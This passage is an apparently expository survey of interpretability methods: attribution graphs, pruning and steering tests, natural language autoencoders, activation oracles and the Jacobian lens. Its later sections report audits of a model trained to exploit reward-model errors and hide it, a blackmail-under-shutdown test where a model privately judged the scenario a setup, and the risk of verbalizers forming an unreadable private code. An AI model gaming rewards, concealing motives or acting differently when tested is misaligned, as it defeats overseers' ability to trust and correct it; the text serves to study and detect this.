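This ranking finds features without anyone having to name a concept. But it counts weak activity as much as strong, and a feature that was active in only two articles, both misclassified, would score 100%. It also shows only which features accompany an error, not which ones cause it.

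Five PhD students who worked on interpretability or explainability tried SAEfarer in two-hour video calls, with 30 minutes to explore the news model freely. They gave it an average of 79 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire, which counts as "good". Like the ConceptViz study, this pilot had no comparison tool and did not measure whether the students' conclusions were right. The students wanted to read whole articles, because they often couldn't tell from a snippet whether the model was wrong or the article had the wrong category. Three wanted to search for features by token, and most wanted to see every feature active on a given text, so people who start from the model's mistakes evidently need other ways to find features too.

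### Browsing from coarse to fine

A map of a million points is too crowded to read, so Marcílio-Jr and Eler's tool, Concept Explorer, shows a few representatives first. It links features with similar labels, then simulates random walks along the links. The features that the walks visit most often become landmarks and form the next level up. Repeating this produces coarser and coarser maps. Each landmark represents a set of features on the level below, called its region of influence. When the user selects a landmark, the tool draws a new map of that region alone.

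The researchers demonstrated it on 36,864 features from SmolLM2, a small open model. One landmark for symbols and markers represented 20 features, which separated on the lower map into programming symbols, placeholders and list separators. In a region about punctuation, they found a rare feature for dashes and list markers. This was only a usage scenario, and they did not run a user study.

Concept Explorer treats small regions and isolated points as signs of a rare concept. Since the map is built from labels, an isolated feature may instead have an oddly worded label. The activity histogram on the feature's page would show whether the feature is rarely active.

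Coarse-to-fine browsing also has a problem that grows with the collection. Suppose each screen offers 30 choices. Four levels reach 810,000 features, so a million need five. If the reader picks the right branch 90% of the time, the chance of arriving is

$$0.9^5 \approx 0.59$$

A reader who chooses correctly nine times out of ten on each screen will therefore miss the feature in about four searches in ten. Showing fewer choices per screen doesn't solve this, because it adds levels. With four choices per screen, searching a million features takes ten levels, and the reader would have to choose correctly about 95% of the time on each screen to do equally well.

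The top levels need the most care because their names are the broadest and a wrong choice there wastes every later screen. In the ConceptViz scenario, the expert reached the plant feature through "scientific", then a group about food, then one called "environmental". Someone guessing from the names alone could easily have gone elsewhere. If better names raised the success rate on each of the first two screens to 99%, the chance of reaching the right feature would rise to 71%. Designers can measure this rate before release by picking features at random, describing them to people and asking which branch they would open. They can then rewrite the names that mislead people most often, and put a feature in two places if people look for it in both.

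Backtracking helps even more. If readers always noticed a wrong turn and could try once more at each level, again with a 90% chance of choosing correctly, they would succeed 99% of the time per level and 95% overall. If they noticed only half of their wrong turns, they would succeed 75% of the time overall. Each screen should therefore show a few actual features from every branch, because a reader who sees only another set of broad names may not notice the mistake until the bottom level. The interface should keep the path taken visible and the rejected branches one click away. It should also keep the same layout when the reader returns, as *Ptolemy* does by anchoring its map to a fixed set of points.

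## Tracing one answer through the model and testing the account

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might work out the state and then recall its capital, or it might have memorised a similar sentence. Finding a Texas feature in the model isn't enough to tell which. To find out, a researcher has to trace how features influenced each other on this prompt, cut the trace down to a readable size, and test the resulting account on the model.

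### Building the graph

Lindsey and colleagues traced the Dallas prompt with a cross-layer transcoder, whose features take their input at one layer but can contribute to the MLP outputs of many later ones. A single-layer transcoder needs a new feature every time the model repeats a step. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", single-layer transcoders produced a path of seven consecutive Copenhagen features, while the cross-layer version needed only features in the first layer. The shorter path is easier to read, but if the model really does pass the concept along in stages, the graph doesn't show them.

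The transcoder is also only an approximation. *Circuit Tracing*, Anthropic's methods paper, reports that when the transcoder replaced all the MLPs in an 18-layer research model, the most likely next token matched the original model's about half the time. Researchers therefore correct the replacement for each prompt by adding back the transcoder's errors as fixed error terms. They also freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much each position takes from earlier ones, and the factors that rescale activations. The corrected version gives exactly the same output as the original model on that prompt. This is no evidence that it uses the same steps, because the error terms would force a match however poor the transcoder was.

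The graph has four kinds of node: the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the likely outputs. Freezing attention and rescaling makes the direct effect of one feature on another linear, so the edge from source $s$ to target $t$ has a simple weight:

$$e_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the source's activity and $w_{s\to t}$ is the strength of the connection. If a Dallas feature has an activity of 5 and a connection of 0.8 to a Texas feature, it adds 4 to the Texas feature's input. The total input is the sum of all the incoming edges.

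In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the transcoder has 235 active features per token on average. The Dallas prompt is about ten tokens long, so its graph would start with roughly 2,350 features and more than a million possible edges. Reading the feature pages alone would take nearly 20 hours at 30 seconds per page.

### Pruning it

Pruning keeps the nodes that most influence the output, whether directly or through other nodes. The method in *Circuit Tracing* first makes all edge weights positive, then rescales them so that the edges into each node add up to 1. The results go into a matrix $A$, with a row for each target and a column for each source. $A$ contains the direct influences, $A^2$ contains the influences that take two steps, and so on. Adding them gives the total influence of every node on every other:

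$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

$I$ is the identity matrix. The sum ends because influence only runs forward through the model. The output's row of $B$ gives each node's influence on the output. If the graph includes several possible outputs, the method averages their rows, weighted by probability.

A graph of four nodes is small enough to work out by hand. Suppose it has features for Dallas, the word "Fact" and Texas, plus the output "Austin". The Texas feature receives 4 from Dallas and −1 from "Fact". "Austin" receives 5 from Texas, 3 directly from Dallas and 2 from "Fact". With the nodes in the order Dallas, "Fact", Texas, "Austin", the matrices are

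$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 & 0\\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 0\\ 0.8 & 0.2 & 0 & 0\\ 0.3 & 0.2 & 0.5 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \qquad A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 & 0\\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 0\\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 0\\ 0.4 & 0.1 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

All higher powers are zero, so the bottom row of $B$ is 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0. Dallas has more influence than Texas, although its direct edge to the output is weaker, because it gains 0.4 through Texas. The three influences add up to 1.5. Dallas and Texas account for 1.2 of this, or 80%, so a threshold of 80% removes "Fact".

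Next, each edge gets a score equal to its rescaled weight multiplied by the influence of the node it leads to, with the output counting as 1. After rescaling, Texas gets all of its input from Dallas, while "Austin" gets 0.625 from Texas and 0.375 from Dallas. The two edges of the Dallas–Texas–Austin route therefore score 0.625 each, and the direct edge from Dallas to "Austin" scores 0.375. Keeping 98% of the total score preserves all three edges. Keeping only 75% would delete the direct edge, so the reader would see only the two-step route.

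An influence score doesn't distinguish promotion from inhibition. In the example, "Fact" made the Texas feature less active, but this counted towards the influence of "Fact" just as making the feature more active would have. A screen therefore has to show separately whether an edge promotes or inhibits its target.

Anthropic's defaults keep about 80% of the node influence and 98% of the remaining edge influence. *Circuit Tracing* calls these thresholds arbitrary and says that the researchers chose them by hand, to keep the important paths in a graph of manageable size. They typically leave a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. The paper gives figures for one prompt, which asks for the acronym of the "International Advanced Security Group":

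| Node influence kept | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Completeness is the share of the input to important nodes that the graph accounts for. Error terms and pruned nodes count as unexplained. Cutting the graph from 236 nodes to 55 saves a reader about an hour and a half, at 30 seconds per node, but raises the unexplained share from 13% to 30%.

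A stricter measure, the replacement score, counts only paths that run from the prompt to the output without passing through anything unexplained. The explained share shrinks with each step, so if each step accounts for 80% of its input, two steps account for 64% and four for only 41%. On one of the paper's prompts, cross-layer and single-layer transcoders had nearly equal completeness, 0.80 and 0.78, but their replacement scores were 0.61 and 0.37.

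A threshold that works with one transcoder may not suit another. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, used single-layer transcoders on Gemma 2 2B. Keeping 70% of the influence left them with about 585 features per graph, compared with 27 nodes in the acronym example. They had to lower the threshold to 40% to get between 40 and 80 features. A tool should therefore let readers choose the number of nodes and show them how much influence the graph leaves out.

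### Reading and grouping

*circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) presents an open-source library that builds, prunes and displays these graphs for open models with up to 14 billion parameters. People can also use it through Neuronpedia without writing code. The screen has four panes. The first shows the whole graph, and the second lists the nodes that most affect the selected node and those it most affects. The third shows the selected feature's page, and the fourth collects the nodes the reader has pinned.

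A reader of the Dallas graph might start at "Austin", open its strongest inputs, and use the example texts to work out what each one stands for. They would then label and pin the useful ones and repeat this one step further back. The page's URL stores the pinned nodes and groups, so a colleague can open the same circuit and a program can extract the features for an experiment.

Researchers then group the pinned features into supernodes. In another acronym prompt, three features were active on the word "Digital", each for different capitalisations and contexts. Only the word's first letter mattered on this prompt, and all three features fed into the same later features, so the researchers treated them as one step. On a prompt about electronics, the same features might belong in separate groups. Features in a supernode should generally promote each other and push later features in the same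 direction. The Anthropic team tried to automate the grouping by clustering features with similar directions or similar edges, but no method produced all the groups they needed.

Labels can be wrong at this stage too. Anthropic's researchers thought one feature stood for sums ending in 5, because of what followed it in the example texts. They then plotted its activity over 10,000 additions and found that it detected a number ending in 6 being added to one ending in 9. They could check every case because the task was narrow, and they suspect that their labels for vaguer concepts, such as kinds of harmful request, contain worse mistakes.

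For the Dallas prompt, this work produces a testable hypothesis that the Dallas features activate the Texas features, "capital" activates a group of features that promotes the names of capitals, and the two routes together promote "Austin". The hypothesis also includes the shortcut, a direct path from Dallas to "Austin".

*Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (Birardi, 2025) puts the time for all this at about two hours per prompt for an experienced user. Patel and colleagues put it at one to two hours. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of their prompts. At two hours per prompt, that success rate would mean a full working day per insight. People can produce graphs much faster than they can analyse them. When Anthropic announced the open-source tools, it included graphs that it had not yet analysed and invited others to look for circuits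 in them.

### Having a language model form the groups

Patel and colleagues automated the grouping with GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model. It first describes each feature from five example texts and the tokens the feature promotes or suppresses. It then sorts the descriptions in three passes:

1. It groups the 50 most influential features and names the groups, leaving out any that seem irrelevant.
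2. It goes through the other features in batches of 50, adding each to an existing group, leaving it out or, rarely, starting a new group.
3. It merges equivalent groups, drops irrelevant ones and moves misplaced features.

The instructions separate features that represent a concept from those that promote the word for it, so "Texas" and "say Texas" go in different groups. A heavily pruned graph costs about five cents, and a graph of 585 features costs about 60 cents.

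To compare these groups with human-made ones, the researchers used 15 graphs that people had annotated for circuit-tracer. A language model described each group, and a judge model was then given two tasks. In the first, it had to pick the one feature out of ten that belonged to the group. In the second, it had to pick which five of ten texts activated the group's features.

| Groups | Features grouped per graph | Right feature chosen | Right texts chosen |
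|---|---|---|---|
| Made by people | 33.7 | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| Automated, top 50 features | 26.9 | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| Automated, all features | 207.5 | 93.4% | 83.2% |
| Random | – | 22.1% | 54.7% |

The automated groups do much better on the first test, which favours them because the pipeline sorts features by their written descriptions and the judge matches features to groups using the same kind of description. People may also have grouped features by their role in the graph, which the descriptions don't cover. The second test uses the texts themselves, and the automated and human-made groups do about equally well on it.

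The researchers then wrote 100 prompts like the Dallas one, half about US states and half about countries. The pipeline found a group for the intermediate state or country in 97 of them. In two of the other three, it missed features that were present, and in the third, the pruned graph had no such features. GPT-5 mini has the prompt as part of its input, so it could produce a Texas group from the mention of Dallas rather than from the features. The researchers instructed it to take group names only from the feature descriptions, but steering gives better reassurance. Setting the groups' activity to zero made the right answer less likely, and doubling it made the right answer more likely, even on prompts that the model being studied had originally got wrong.

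The pipeline did poorly on arithmetic. Earlier research had found that models add numbers by estimating the size of the answer while separately working out its last digit. From about 200 addition prompts, the pipeline produced 1,885 groups, but only 12 had names that described any step of a calculation. Most were named after symbols in the prompt, such as "plus sign". Yet in a sample of 20 graphs from these prompts, the judge still chose the right feature 87% of the time. A high score therefore means that the features in a group belong together, but the group may not explain any of the calculation.

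The pipeline ignores where features are in the model and how they are connected. Birardi's alternative runs extra prompts that each target one concept, then groups features by how they respond to those prompts. It therefore relies less on the wording of descriptions.

Automated grouping may be most useful for choosing which graphs people should examine. Patel and colleagues automatically annotated 1,000 graphs of sentences from Wikipedia, which would have taken people at least 1,000 hours. A language model rated the graphs, and the researchers found two interesting ones among the ten rated highest. It is unknown how many of the other 990 were interesting. In one of the two, Gemma completed "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork". Features for rivers were active although the prompt mentioned no water, and when the researchers let the model continue, it wrote "Fork of the Flathead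 River". They suggest that it had planned ahead.

### What the graph leaves out

Some of the computation is missing from the graph even before anyone prunes it. Error nodes have edges going out but none coming in, so a reader cannot trace back past them. In one example from *Circuit Tracing*, Claude refused a malware request written in scrambled spelling and capitals. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not find out what had triggered the refusal. Auditors can expect this problem often, because transcoders are likely to do worst on unusual text.

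The graph also doesn't explain why the model attends to a particular word. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally", and the graph correctly traces this to the earlier "Sally". The model probably attended to that word because it came after "Aunt", but the graph doesn't show this. Similarly, when the model chose answer B to a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the choice to the letter B but didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct.

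Inactive features can also matter. Claude has "can't answer" features that it suppresses when it recognises a name. To explain why it answered a question about Michael Jordan, a reader needs to know that these features were inactive, but the graph includes only active ones. The Anthropic team found these features by comparing the prompt with one about an invented person, Michael Batkin, and looking at features active on either prompt. A tool could offer this comparison whenever someone opens a graph.

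Finally, each graph covers a single prompt. *The Circuits Research Landscape* (Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen, 2025), a joint review by researchers from several organisations, describes attribution graphs as "execution traces". A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but not directly how it adds numbers in general. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* used the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". Earlier work had found neurons in GPT-2 that promote years later than any given starting year. One of the most influential features in Goodfire's graph promoted years after about 12 regardless of the starting year, so it could promote 62 even when the war began in 90. Another had an effect only for starting years from 06 to 14. Both features fit the 1711 prompt, but a reader would be wrong to take them for the model's general method.

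Even a simple step may involve different features from one prompt to the next. Anthropic's researchers wrote twelve prompts that Claude completes with "during" and found no feature active on all twelve. A supernode called "say during" would therefore need different members on different prompts, which makes it hard to check whether a circuit generalises.

### Steering as a test

*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, a 2026 version of Birardi's work, notes that people often don't check feature labels by intervention. Lindsey and colleagues did check theirs, and they settled on their labels and groups before measuring any effects, so the results could have proved the labels and groups wrong.

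As the researchers' account of the Dallas prompt predicted, suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but not the group that promotes capitals, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "capital" weakened the capital-promoting group and left Texas largely unchanged. When the researchers suppressed the capital-promoting group directly, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital. Swapping Texas for California produced "Sacramento", and other swaps also worked, though some places that aren't US states needed a stronger intervention.

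An experiment's value as evidence depends on how the change is made. Anthropic's method, constrained patching, calculates the changed MLP outputs once, holds them fixed up to a chosen layer, and lets the model run normally from there. Direct effects up to that layer are bound to agree with the graph, because the experiment repeats the same linear calculation. If the Texas features become less active after the Dallas features are suppressed, that may therefore not be evidence that the graph is right. The test is whether later steps change as the graph predicts, and Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to changes in the model's output.

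In circuit-tracer, the user specifies a layer, a position, a feature and a new value. For example, (8, 3, 3829, 5.0) sets feature 3829 in layer 8, at position 3, to an activity of 5. The library returns the new output scores and feature activities. By default it uses iterative patching, which recalculates features inside the chosen range of layers. This captures more downstream effects, but the transcoder's errors can build up. Someone repeating an Anthropic experiment with the default settings would therefore run a different test, so the interface should show the method next to the result.

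Across 20 prompts, *Circuit Tracing* compared the influence of one feature on another in the graph with the effect of removing the first feature on the second. The rank correlation was 0.72, so the graph is a fairly good guide to which links matter. One layer after a change, the effects in the replacement model and the real model had similar directions (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew considerably over later layers. Long chains are therefore less trustworthy than short ones, and the far end of a long chain is the best place to start testing.

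### What a result proves

An intervention tests whether one site, meaning particular features at particular layers and positions, is necessary or sufficient for an answer. A site can be sufficient without being necessary when the model has more than one route to the answer. For example, if the Texas route and the shortcut could each produce "Austin" alone, the model wouldn't need both. A site can also be necessary without being sufficient, as when the model needs both Texas and "capital".

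| Experiment | Result | Conclusion for this prompt and site |
|---|---|---|
| Set the Texas features to zero | The answer changes | The model needed them for this answer |
| Set the Texas features to zero | The answer stays the same | The model didn't need them, though it may still have used them |
| Replace Texas activity with California activity | The answer becomes "Sacramento" | The swap was sufficient, given the rest of the prompt |
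| Replace Texas activity with California activity | The answer stays the same | The swap was not sufficient, perhaps because another route overrode it |

None of these results shows that the features do the same job on other prompts. To support that claim, a researcher would have to use the same features on new prompts and predict the results in advance.

The first two rows assume that the experimenter sets the features to zero. Anthropic's researchers usually multiplied their activity by −1 or a more negative number instead. This gives the model a signal against Texas, which is a stronger change than removing the Texas signal. A changed answer then shows that the features can affect the output, but it is weaker evidence that the model needed them.

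### When an experiment misleads

Other parts of the model may compensate for an intervention and dampen its effect. *Circuit Tracing* mentions that components that were inactive at first could do this. Suppose the Texas route adds 6 to the score for "Austin" and the shortcut adds 2. If suppressing Texas raises the shortcut's contribution to 7, the total falls only from 8 to 7, and the experimenter may wrongly conclude that Texas hardly mattered.

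On screen, the output barely changes while other features become more active. A tool that updates only the nodes of the original graph will miss features that were previously inactive, so it should also list any that have newly become active. The experimenter can then suppress these together with the Texas features. If the original answer now becomes much less likely, the newly active features were compensating in the first experiment. Anthropic's experiments keep attention patterns fixed, which stops the model from compensating by attending to other words. They may therefore find a larger effect than the same change would have if attention could adjust.

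Steering too strongly causes the opposite mistake, because a large enough push can change the output through almost any feature. Strong steering can still be legitimate, because a supernode usually captures only part of a mechanism. In the "DAG" acronym example, one group contained a single feature that acted on the output indirectly. Multiplying its activity by −1 made little difference, while multiplying it by −5 had a visible effect. That fits the graph, but it could also mean that the experimenter kept increasing the push until the output changed.

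A single before-and-after result cannot distinguish these, so a tool should plot the output against steering strength and mark the feature's normal range. If "Sacramento" becomes likely within that range and unrelated words stay unlikely, the experiment supports the account. If nothing changes until the feature's activity is far above normal, and then many unrelated words become likely, the experiment probably doesn't support it. Steering random features at the same strength gives a useful comparison.

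Repeating an intervention at other positions is another good check. When Claude wrote a rhyming couplet, features for the planned rhyme "rabbit" were active at the line break before the second line. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed these features and added features for "green". The final word changed when they did this at the line break, but not at the other positions they tried. If the intervention had worked only because it was too strong, it should have changed the word at those positions as well.

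The choice of layer also affects the result. Anthropic's researchers generally tried several layers and used the one with the greatest effect, which makes effects look larger than they would at a layer chosen beforehand. Showing the results for every layer avoids this.

It is also easy to overinterpret one striking result. Claude normally answers 95 to 36 + 59. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, it answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the last column. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should give a last digit of 2, from 6 + 6, but the model answered 91.

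A patch can also work by activating a route that the model doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda described this in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023). It can happen when an experimenter replaces only the part of an activation that lies along one direction. Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first differs between Dallas and Oakland prompts, but later layers ignore it. The second would change the answer, but it is zero on both prompts. Let the activation be $h_D = (0, 0)$ for Dallas and $h_O = (2, 0)$ for Oakland, and let the experimenter patch along the diagonal direction $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$:

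$$h_D + v\,v^\top(h_O - h_D) = (0,0) + \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(1,1)\cdot\sqrt2 = (1, 1)$$

The second number is now 1, a value it had in neither run, and this changes the answer even though that number carried no information about the state. The first number did carry that information, but it has no effect on the answer. The result therefore wrongly suggests that the model stores the state along $v$ and uses it to choose the capital. The risk of this mistake is greatest when someone has found the direction by searching for whatever changes the output, because that search selects for directions like this one.

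The simplest check is to swap the whole activation. In the example, this gives $(2, 0)$ and the answer stays the same. If replacing everything has less effect than replacing one part, the partial patch has probably made the model do something it never does by itself. A second sign is a later feature that was inactive in both the Dallas and Oakland runs but becomes active after the patch. A tool has to display all three runs side by side to show this.

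## Having a language model describe the internals in words

Attribution graphs are slow to read. A newer approach gives an activation directly to a language model, which describes it in ordinary English. Nobody has to build a graph, collect example texts or interpret features first. Anyone can read the description, but they can't tell from its fluency whether it is true.

### From an activation to a paragraph and back

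The most developed version is the *natural language autoencoder*, which Anthropic published in May 2026. Nobody knows for certain what an activation represents, so there are no correct descriptions to train on. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, get around this by training a second model to rebuild the activation from the description. A description counts as good if the rebuilt activation is close to the original. The method works as follows:

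1. The model under study processes a text, and the researchers record its activation $h$ at one layer and position, usually about two-thirds of the way through the model.
2. A copy of the model, the verbalizer, receives a prompt that asks it to describe a vector, with $h$ in place of one of the prompt's tokens. It writes a description $z$ of four or five short paragraphs.
3. Another copy, the reconstructor, reads only $z$ and outputs its estimate of the activation, $\hat h$.
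4. Training adjusts both copies to reduce the average squared error:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2\right]$$

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, and the verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, which makes it more likely to write descriptions that lead to small reconstruction errors. The researchers report the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 if the reconstructor does no better than always guessing the average activation and 1 if it is perfect.

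This objective doesn't require readable English, so the two copies could develop a code that people can't read. In some early runs, the text became garbled even as the reconstructions improved. The researchers therefore use a warm start, in which Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and lists what a language model must be "thinking about" where each snippet ends. They train both copies on these lists before applying reinforcement learning. The reconstructions explain 30–40% of the variance after the warm start and 60–80% after reinforcement learning.

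Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the finished system's descriptions contained a private code by paraphrasing them, shuffling their paragraphs and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so the ordinary meaning of the words seems to carry most of the information. However, the writing got steadily worse during training, which rewards reconstruction and not style.

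The researchers also set five tasks on which they knew roughly what an activation should contain, such as a user trait that the text implied. Scores improved during training for all three Claude models they tried, though some gains were small. Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86% on a classification task, so most of its accuracy came from the warm start. A language model that only read the original text would probably do well on all five tasks. They are fair for comparing stages of training, but they don't show that the descriptions reveal anything a transcript would not.

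### What the descriptions turned up in Claude

Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 provides better evidence. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied five such transcripts, each involving a different language. The descriptions mentioned the right language well before the model used it and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages. In the Russian case, the prompt contained the word "vodka", but the descriptions mentioned "Russian" before that word. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

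The researchers suspected that some of the training data paired prompts translated into English with responses left in the original language, and they later found such data. This finding is convincing because it doesn't depend on the verbalizer. The example also shows that unprompted descriptions can reveal things few people would think to ask about, such as whether the model had identified the user as a Russian speaker.

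The audit also covered evaluation awareness, which means that a model represents its situation as a test. A safety test is less informative if the model would behave differently outside it. In one scenario, the model learns that an engineer who plans to shut it down is having an affair, and the test is whether it blackmails the engineer. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail the engineer and wrote nothing about a test, but a description of its activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

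To measure how common this was, the researchers sampled 50 tokens from each response and counted the transcript as showing awareness if any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. The rate was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never said it suspected a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports a rate of 26% on a popular coding benchmark and below 1% on ordinary conversations.

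These percentages depend heavily on the counting rule. Suppose one description in a thousand mentions a test by mistake, and the mistakes are independent. The share of transcripts counted as aware would then be

$$1 - 0.999^{50} \approx 0.05$$

even if the model never suspected anything. The measure can also miss awareness. On the blackmail test, it gave a lower rate than the model's own written statements did, apparently because 50 tokens are a small sample of a response thousands of tokens long. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the rates only to compare evaluations or conditions.

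They also gave the descriptions to an AI agent auditing a deliberately misaligned version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Training had taught this model to exploit supposed errors in reward models, the systems that score answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. For instance, it added chocolate to recipes because it had learned that reward models give such recipes higher scores. Without access to the training data, agents with the descriptions found the underlying motive in 12–15% of runs, compared with less than 3% for agents with other tools.

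That is a clear improvement, although the agents still failed more than five times out of six. The descriptions did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours the agents found. The choice of layer also mattered. Descriptions from a later layer mentioned particular biases but never the motive that connected them, so an auditor who used only that layer could have missed the motive.

The description of a single token can run to about 500 tokens, or roughly 375 English words. At that length, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 25 hours to read the descriptions of every token in a 1,000-token answer. Generating the descriptions also takes a lot of computation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. A tool therefore has to select positions or summarise the descriptions, either of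 which can hide information.

### Asking a question instead

An *activation oracle* is a language model that answers questions about a model's activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained such oracles on about a million examples. Some examples were questions about instructions the model under study had received, some were yes-or-no questions about a text, and others required the oracle to predict the words before or after the activations it was given.

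The user's question goes into the oracle's prompt along with one placeholder for each activation. At placeholder $i$, the oracle's own activation $h_i$ is combined with the activation under study, $v_i$:

$$h_i' = h_i + \lVert h_i \rVert \frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i \rVert}$$

The rescaling gives the added vector the same length as $h_i$, so the oracle can accept activations from different layers or the difference between two activations.

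In one test, models had learned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. When asked for the word, the oracle was right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method for reading internals. On models that followed a hidden instruction, it scored 59% against 52%. These are good results for a tool that needs only one question, but the oracle named the wrong secret word about four times out of five, so it is not reliable enough to use alone. Karvonen and colleagues warn that it often answers even when its confidence is low, because it was not trained to express uncertainty.

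The question can also suggest the answer. An oracle asked whether a model represents the user as Russian can produce a plausible "yes" from the question alone, so an unprompted description that mentions Russian is stronger evidence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that simple rewording could shift scores by about ten percentage points. When they asked one oracle about a model's response to a query on bypassing electronic locks, it gave a made-up explanation about memorable brand names.

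*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) suggests asking the same question repeatedly. On the secret-word task, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. Keeping only the cases in which at least eight of ten answers agreed raised accuracy to 94.3%, but left only 19.4% of the cases. Per hundred cases, the user would keep about 18 correct answers and lose nearly 30 other correct ones. The method therefore suits someone who needs one reliable fact better than someone who needs to find every problem.

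Some oracles answer "No" to almost every yes-or-no question, so an interface needs to show the oracle's score for "Yes" relative to "No" as well as its answer. On a test for sycophancy, one such oracle answered correctly only half the time, but its score was higher for a sycophantic case than for an ordinary one 83% of the time.

### Getting a list of words

The Jacobian lens returns no sentences. Anthropic introduced it in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, and it lists the words that an activation makes the model more likely to say, either now or later. It starts from a simple question. If the activation at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ changed slightly, how would the final layer change at that position and the ones after it? The answer on one prompt is a matrix of derivatives, called a Jacobian. The lens averages these matrices over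 positions and a thousand prompts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$ and applying the model's usual unembedding step gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens, the special case in which $J_\ell$ leaves the activation unchanged, works well in late layers but badly in early ones, where the model stores information in a different form. The averaging picks out what an activation tends to make the model output across many contexts, rather than in just one.

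In one experiment, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting. In the middle of the word "crookedly", the lens listed "arithmetic" in early layers, "nine" in later ones and then "seven", none of which appeared in the output.

Researchers can directly test whether the words listed by the lens affect the model's answer, because each word corresponds to a direction in the activation. When they asked the model to think of a sport, "Soccer" appeared in the lens just before the model named it. They then swapped the "Soccer" direction for the "Rugby" direction, and the model answered "Rugby". Across many such swaps, the new item was among the model's five most likely answers 88% of the time.

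A word's absence from the list means much less. The lens covers only words that are single tokens, and in roughly the first third of the layers its lists are mostly noise. A model can also use information without the lens showing it. When the researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to continue a passage that called for an adjective, it produced one, but "adjective" never appeared in the lens's lists. The word did appear when they asked which part of speech came next. An auditor could therefore find nothing suspicious on the list even though the model was using the information the auditor was looking for.

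Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version, the J++ lens. It groups similar activations, computes a Jacobian for each group and largely discards the groups that give poor lists. In their tests, it found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably.

| Method | What the user provides | What comes back | Most direct check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural language autoencoder | An activation | A few paragraphs on whatever the verbalizer picks out | Edit the text, rebuild the activation and steer with the difference |
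| Activation oracle | One or more activations and a question | An answer in words | Repeat and reword the question, then test the answer on the model |
| Jacobian lens | An activation | A ranked list of single tokens | Swap one word's direction for another's and see whether the output follows |

### How a good reconstruction can come from a false description

Natural language autoencoders often get details wrong. For the paper's couplet about a hungry rabbit, one description correctly gave "rabbit" as the coming rhyme but also quoted the line "Wearing my white jacket", which wasn't in the prompt. For a text on Korean historical records, another named a particular chronicle that the text didn't mention. The rate of such errors was substantial and stayed about the same throughout training.

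Training on reconstruction error doesn't remove these mistakes, because a false detail can improve the reconstruction. Suppose an activation has two numbers, one for Korean history and one for a named king, and its value is $(3, 0)$. The reconstructor turns the cautious description "a text about Korean history" into $(2, 0)$, for a squared error of 1. It turns "a text about the Korean king Jungjong" into $(3, 0.5)$, for a squared error of 0.25. Training would then favour the second description, even though the text never mentions the king. Consistent with this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims harmed the reconstruction most, but deleting false claims related to the topic harmed it more than deleting unrelated false claims.

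Because the verbalizer is also a language model, it may infer the topic from the activation and then fill in plausible details that such a text would normally contain. Readers can easily catch false quotations by checking the original text, but false claims about the model's reasoning are harder to catch. For example, the verbalizer could infer from the activation that the text describes a blackmail scenario and report that the model finds it suspicious, even if the activation contains no sign of suspicion. The warm start may encourage this, because it trains the verbalizer on Opus 4.5's guesses about what a model would be thinking.

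Bauer and colleagues call a related problem *text inversion*. An oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activation and base its answer on that text. Any model could do the same by reading the transcript, so the answer, even if correct, is not evidence of how the original model processed the text.

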